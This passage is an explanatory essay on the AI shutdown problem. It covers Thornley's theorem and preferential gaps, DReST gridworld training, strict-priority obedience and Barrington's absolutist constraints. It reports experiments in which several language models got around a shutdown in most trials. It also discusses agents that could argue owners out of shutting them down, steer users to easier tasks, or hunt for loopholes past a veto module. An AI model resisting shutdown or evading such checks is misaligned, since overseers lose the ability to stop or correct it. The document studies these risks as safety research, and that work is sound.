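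Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove the general version for a robot that learns a person's utilities from her choices. If she never makes mistakes, the robot always does at least as well by deferring to her. If she sometimes makes mistakes, it will defer only if it is uncertain about what she wants. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 imperfect choices. A robot that used a single best estimate of the utilities never deferred, while robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did.

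This safeguard weakens as the AI becomes more confident. Its effect is also hard to predict if the human and the AI each know things the other doesn't. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), giving either of them more information can increase or decrease how much the AI defers to the human.

### The shutdown theorem

Thornley's case against building coherent agents starts from what he calls the shutdown problem. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

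Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out Thornley's first theorem. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Suppose the chances of a press are 50%, 10% and 90% respectively, and the agent values what it expects to happen at 10 if it stays on and 2 if it shuts down. Then

leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6

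preventing a press is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2

causing a press is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8.

The agent will therefore protect itself from the button. If it valued shutting down more than staying on, it would try to get the button pressed. The theorem is that any such preference leads the agent to interfere, given six assumptions:

1. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
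2. Its preferences are transitive.
3. It prefers a larger chance of the better of two lotteries.
4. It doesn't mind if someone moves probability between prizes that it finds equally good.
5. It uses backward induction.
6. It doesn't care whether a history includes an attempt to manipulate the button, as long as everything else is the same.

Completeness, which isn't on the list, matters for the next step. A developer could try to make the agent indifferent by raising the value of shutting down to 10. If a new order then makes staying on worth 10.1, the agent will protect itself again, and if a cancellation makes staying on worth 9.9, it will try to get itself shut down. With complete and transitive preferences, any small change breaks the tie, as an extra dollar did for someone indifferent between the egg and the album. An agent has to notice small changes to do its job well. Thornley's second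 result, as Benavoli and colleagues summarize it, is that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one state of the button to the other. They add that an agent that cares about the future may give something up now to control the button later.

Thorstad doubts that this makes catastrophe likely, and he focuses on the sixth assumption. His dog prefers to eat the disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when he tells it to. An AI could likewise prefer to keep working unless someone asks it to stop. The request could change its beliefs, because people who urgently want to shut an AI down probably have a reason. It could also change what the AI wants, if the AI cares about respecting people's wishes and so dislikes histories in which it ignores a request.

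An agent like this could satisfy all four axioms, so Thorstad's point removes one reason to give up coherence. But developers would have to make the agent care enough about requests, and Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike manipulating the button.

Thorstad describes some evidence from language models. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others reduced its rate to 2%. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three leading models no longer resisted at all once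 their instructions included how to shut down.

These results support Thorstad's claim that a request can change what a model does. They also suggest that the effect depends on details a developer might overlook. Benavoli and colleagues note that most of the models resisted *more* when the same instruction was in the system prompt, where developers usually put instructions that should take precedence.

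### Leaving gaps between shorter and longer histories

Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness. The agent would have a preference between two histories only if they were the same length. A warehouse robot would prefer packing 50 boxes in an hour to packing 40 in an hour, but it would have a preferential gap between packing 50 boxes in one hour and packing 400 in eight. Raising the 400 to 500 wouldn't give it a preference.

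A gap permits either choice, so this robot could still pick the longer history every time. The training therefore aims for an agent that chooses among lengths at random. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents in gridworlds, which are simple games on a grid of squares. The agents collected coins and could step on a button that delayed the end of the game. The researchers used a reward called DReST, for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories", and scored the agents on two measures. If P(l) is the probability that the agent's history has length l, then

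Neutrality = −(the sum, over all lengths l, of P(l) × log₂ P(l))

For each length, the expected number of coins the agent collects is divided by the highest expected number that any policy could collect in that length. Usefulness is the average of these ratios, weighted by the probability of each length.

Neutrality is highest when every length is equally likely, and usefulness is highest when the agent makes the best use of whatever time it has. Cullen and colleagues report that agents trained with DReST came close to the maximum on both.

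To see what these scores reward, suppose an agent can collect one coin before the game ends, or press the button and collect ten. All three agents below collect as many coins as they can in the time they have.

| How often the agent presses the button | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average number of coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 90% of the time | 0.47 | 1 | 9.1 |
| Half the time | 1 | 1 | 5.5 |

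The third agent gets perfect scores but collects the fewest coins. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax and points out that it has no upper limit, because the agent would press the button only half the time even if the longer game offered a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word.

An agent with perfect scores also presses the button to delay the end of the game half the time. The benefit appears when resisting shutdown would make the agent get less done. Suppose the warehouse robot could make an early shutdown less likely by spending a few minutes blocking the door, but would pack one fewer box as a result. It would then have packed one box fewer than it could have, whether the shutdown came early or late. A robot that only tries to do its best for each possible shutdown time has no reason to block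 the door.

For the same reason, the robot wouldn't spend those minutes recharging its battery, if a flat battery counts as the end of its history. Developers could reduce this problem by having people or separate software decide how long the robot runs, so that it would only have to use its time well. That would be harder to do with an agent that works alone for months and has to keep itself running.

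### Gaps between contexts

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend Thornley's proposal from shutdown to any change in what an AI is working on. They argue that an AI doesn't have to meet the standard of expected utility theory, because agents with preferential gaps can avoid money pumps and because maximizing most utility functions takes too much computation. They also argue that meeting the standard isn't enough, because the theory takes an agent's basic preferences as given. An agent that wants to addict as many people as possible to gambling can satisfy every axiom, and the theory provides no grounds for saying it should want something else.

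One of their reasons for leaving gaps in an AI's preferences is that people's preferences have gaps. If you have no preference between the job in Lisbon and the job in Leeds, an AI that decides Lisbon is best might steer you towards it before you have made up your mind. Benavoli and colleagues identify a related problem in how developers collect data. Suppose you weigh salary against location differently each time someone makes you choose between the two jobs. Your answers will conflict, and a robot that assumes you have a single utility function will conclude that you make mistakes. If it is also certain about your utilities, it will stop deferring to you.

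They solve this by letting you say that you can't compare the jobs, and by having the robot learn several utility functions. They prove that if you are otherwise rational, deferring to you is never dominated. This guarantee is weaker than the one for a single utility function, where deferring was at least as good as every alternative. When the robot can't compare deferring with acting, the theorem doesn't rule out acting.

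The second reason Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give is safety. Most existing AI systems work like tools. They do one task and have no preferences about what happens outside it. A general assistant works on many tasks and may know that it does. Developers might try to keep it tool-like by giving it a separate reward for each context, such as writing code or planning a trip. But an assistant that maximizes the total reward across contexts still has complete preferences, and it has a reason to prefer the easy contexts. It might persuade a user to ask for a simple program instead of a difficult one.

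They propose that the assistant should have complete preferences only among histories with the same schedule of contexts, meaning the same tasks at the same times. It would try to write the best program while the user wanted one, then plan the best trip once the user wanted a trip instead, but it would have a gap between any two histories with different schedules. Shutdown is a special case in which the assistant moves to a context that never gives it any more reward.

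This design has the same kind of drawback as Thornley's. A good assistant should sometimes suggest a different task, for example by telling a user who asks for a new program that a free one already exists. An assistant with no preference between schedules has no reason of its own to suggest this, unless the developers count such advice as part of the current task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that developers might be able to make coherent agents safe, and say it is unclear how to engineer incomplete preferences at scale.

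### Giving shutdown strict priority

Another option is to keep preferences complete but make obedience more important than everything else. Benavoli and colleagues consider a robot whose utility is the sum of a value for its work and a value for its response to a shutdown command. They prove that the robot will obey in every case only if the second value depends on the command, so that shutting down is better when the person has asked for it and worse when she hasn't. A robot might not learn this from people's choices, because if the data don't record whether there was a command, it will learn either that people like it to shut down or that they don't, depending on which was more common.

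So far the robot can be coherent, but developers have to decide how much obedience is worth. If obeying a command to shut down is worth 50 and each remaining task is worth 10, the robot will obey with four tasks left but not with six. Enough tasks will outweigh any finite value the developers choose. Making obedience infinitely valuable doesn't help, because infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 20, so an obedient robot would have no preference about how well it did its work.

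Benavoli and colleagues instead use two utilities in order of priority, as in the example of immortality and green socks. The robot's obedience comes first, and its work matters only when choosing between equally obedient options. Such utilities are called non-Archimedean because no amount of the lower value can make up for a loss of the higher one, and they violate the continuity axiom.

Despite the paper's title, the proofs don't show that safety always requires utilities that give obedience strict priority. If there is a limit on how much the robot's work can be worth, a large enough finite bonus for obedience ranks the robot's options exactly as strict priority would. Strict priority is needed only if there is no limit.

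The robot in the model also can't influence whether the command is given. A robot with these priorities is equally obedient whether it shuts down on request or keeps working on request, so it would prefer the request that lets it get more work done. If it could influence its owner, it might try to talk her out of telling it to shut down, which Thornley wanted to rule out.

Uncertainty causes a more serious problem. Suppose that testing its off switch once more always makes the robot slightly more likely to obey a future command. If it ranks options by their chance of obedience, it will keep testing and never start work, much as the person who won't accept any risk of death keeps paying pennies to reduce it. Benavoli and colleagues recognize this difficulty for a rule such as "do not kill", which might stop a robot from ever driving a car. They think a shutdown command is easier to handle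 because it is clear, and because people can prepare for the consequences, as when a pilot is ready to take over from an autopilot. Clarity makes the command easier to interpret, but neither point stops the robot from testing its switch forever.

### Absolute constraints that allow small risks

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes a way to keep strict priorities without this paralysis. His agent has duties, such as a duty not to kill, which come before any amount of good it could do. The agent works out how badly each action can be expected to violate its duties and rounds the result. If the risk is small enough, the result rounds to zero, so the agent can still do things that carry a slight risk of killing someone, such as driving to the shops.

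He offers these constraints mainly as a safeguard against mistakes in the agent's goals. Suppose developers think there is a one-in-a-million chance that they would ever want their AI to kill millions of people, and a one-in-a-hundred chance that it has bad goals that would lead it to do so. If they find that the AI wants to kill millions of people, bad goals are about 10,000 times more likely to be the reason than a situation in which the developers would approve. A ban on such killing will therefore almost always help. A similar constraint could cover shutdown, so that the agent would prefer to stay on but wouldn't interfere with the shutdown button.

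Strict priorities without rounding violate continuity. Rounding removes these violations except in cases exactly at a threshold, but Barrington shows that rounding violates independence. In his example, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and only one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the first chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If any other chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives.

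Ronnie's duty would forbid him to pull the trigger if he knew the first chamber was loaded, and he would have no reason to pull it if he knew it wasn't. But he doesn't know, and a 1% risk of killing rounds to zero, so he should pull it if enough lives are at stake.

Barrington replies to the charge of irrationality that money pumps only show that an agent ends up with a less valuable outcome, and an absolutist doesn't judge actions only by their outcomes. This explains why Ronnie might refuse to kill one person to save many, but it doesn't cover every loss. Suppose someone will tell Ronnie which chamber is loaded unless he pays a penny. He knows that he won't pull the trigger once he has been told, so he pays to stay ignorant and pulls it. He could have kept the penny and pulled the trigger whatever he learned. That plan had the same 1% risk when he made his choice and the same result for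 everyone else, and no duty required him to lose the penny. This is the forcing money pump for independence again.

Barrington has a better answer to the claim that training would remove the constraints. He argues that the coherence argument assumes an AI's reward depends only on the value of outcomes, and developers can use a different reward. They could punish a medical AI for prescribing a headache pill with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even when the patient survives and the headache goes away. Or they could train one module to seek reward and another to veto its riskier plans. The first module would learn not to propose plans that the second will reject. In both cases, an agent that got better at earning reward would also get better at respecting the constraints.

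This is right as long as the reward penalizes the right things. But the module that seeks reward also benefits from finding dangerous plans that the other module fails to detect. Barrington accepts that an agent will look for loopholes, so developers still have to specify the duties precisely and train the agent properly to follow them.

### Whether unusual preferences would last

Each of these designs is useful only if the agent keeps its preferences, and further training could remove them unintentionally. An agent that chooses at random between shorter and longer games will learn to press the button every time if a company rewards it for its total number of coins. An absolutist agent could lose its constraints in the same way if developers later rewarded it only for profit. In both cases the agent would change because the new reward favours different behaviour, not because of a money pump.

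There is little evidence on whether an agent's neutrality or strict priorities would last. The gridworld results show that training can produce agents that are neutral about how long they run, but not that they stay neutral when trained on another reward. Barrington offers arguments but no experiments, and Benavoli and colleagues simulated when a robot defers, not whether strict priorities last. A direct test would be to train agents with DReST until they were neutral, then train them on ordinary tasks and measure their Neutrality throughout. Researchers would also have to repeat the test with language models, because a gridworld agent can't reason about its own training.

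Self-modification is a different risk, because the agent would have to choose it. An agent that prefers longer histories has a reason to keep that preference, since a successor without it would probably run for less time. But an agent with a preferential gap between shorter and longer histories may have no preference about whether to adopt that preference, if doing so sacrifices nothing else it values. If it had a 1% chance of making the change each day, it would have a 97% chance of making it within a year, and it would then have a reason not to change back. Developers would therefore need to prevent the agent from editing itself, or train it to prefer not to, instead of relying on the gap. An absolutist agent is less exposed to this risk, because it could have a duty not to remove its own constraints.

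Repeated choices can defeat a constraint even if the agent's preferences never change. If an agent is allowed to take a 1% risk of killing someone and does so on 100 independent occasions, it has a 63% chance of killing at least one person. Barrington suggests making the rounding stricter as the agent takes more risks. The agent would then have to remember its past risks, just as an agent following Thornley's policy has to remember the options it has turned down. If a company runs 100 copies of the agent and each keeps its own record, every copy could take a 1% risk and stay within its limit. The copies would need a shared record, or a limit that applied to all of them together.
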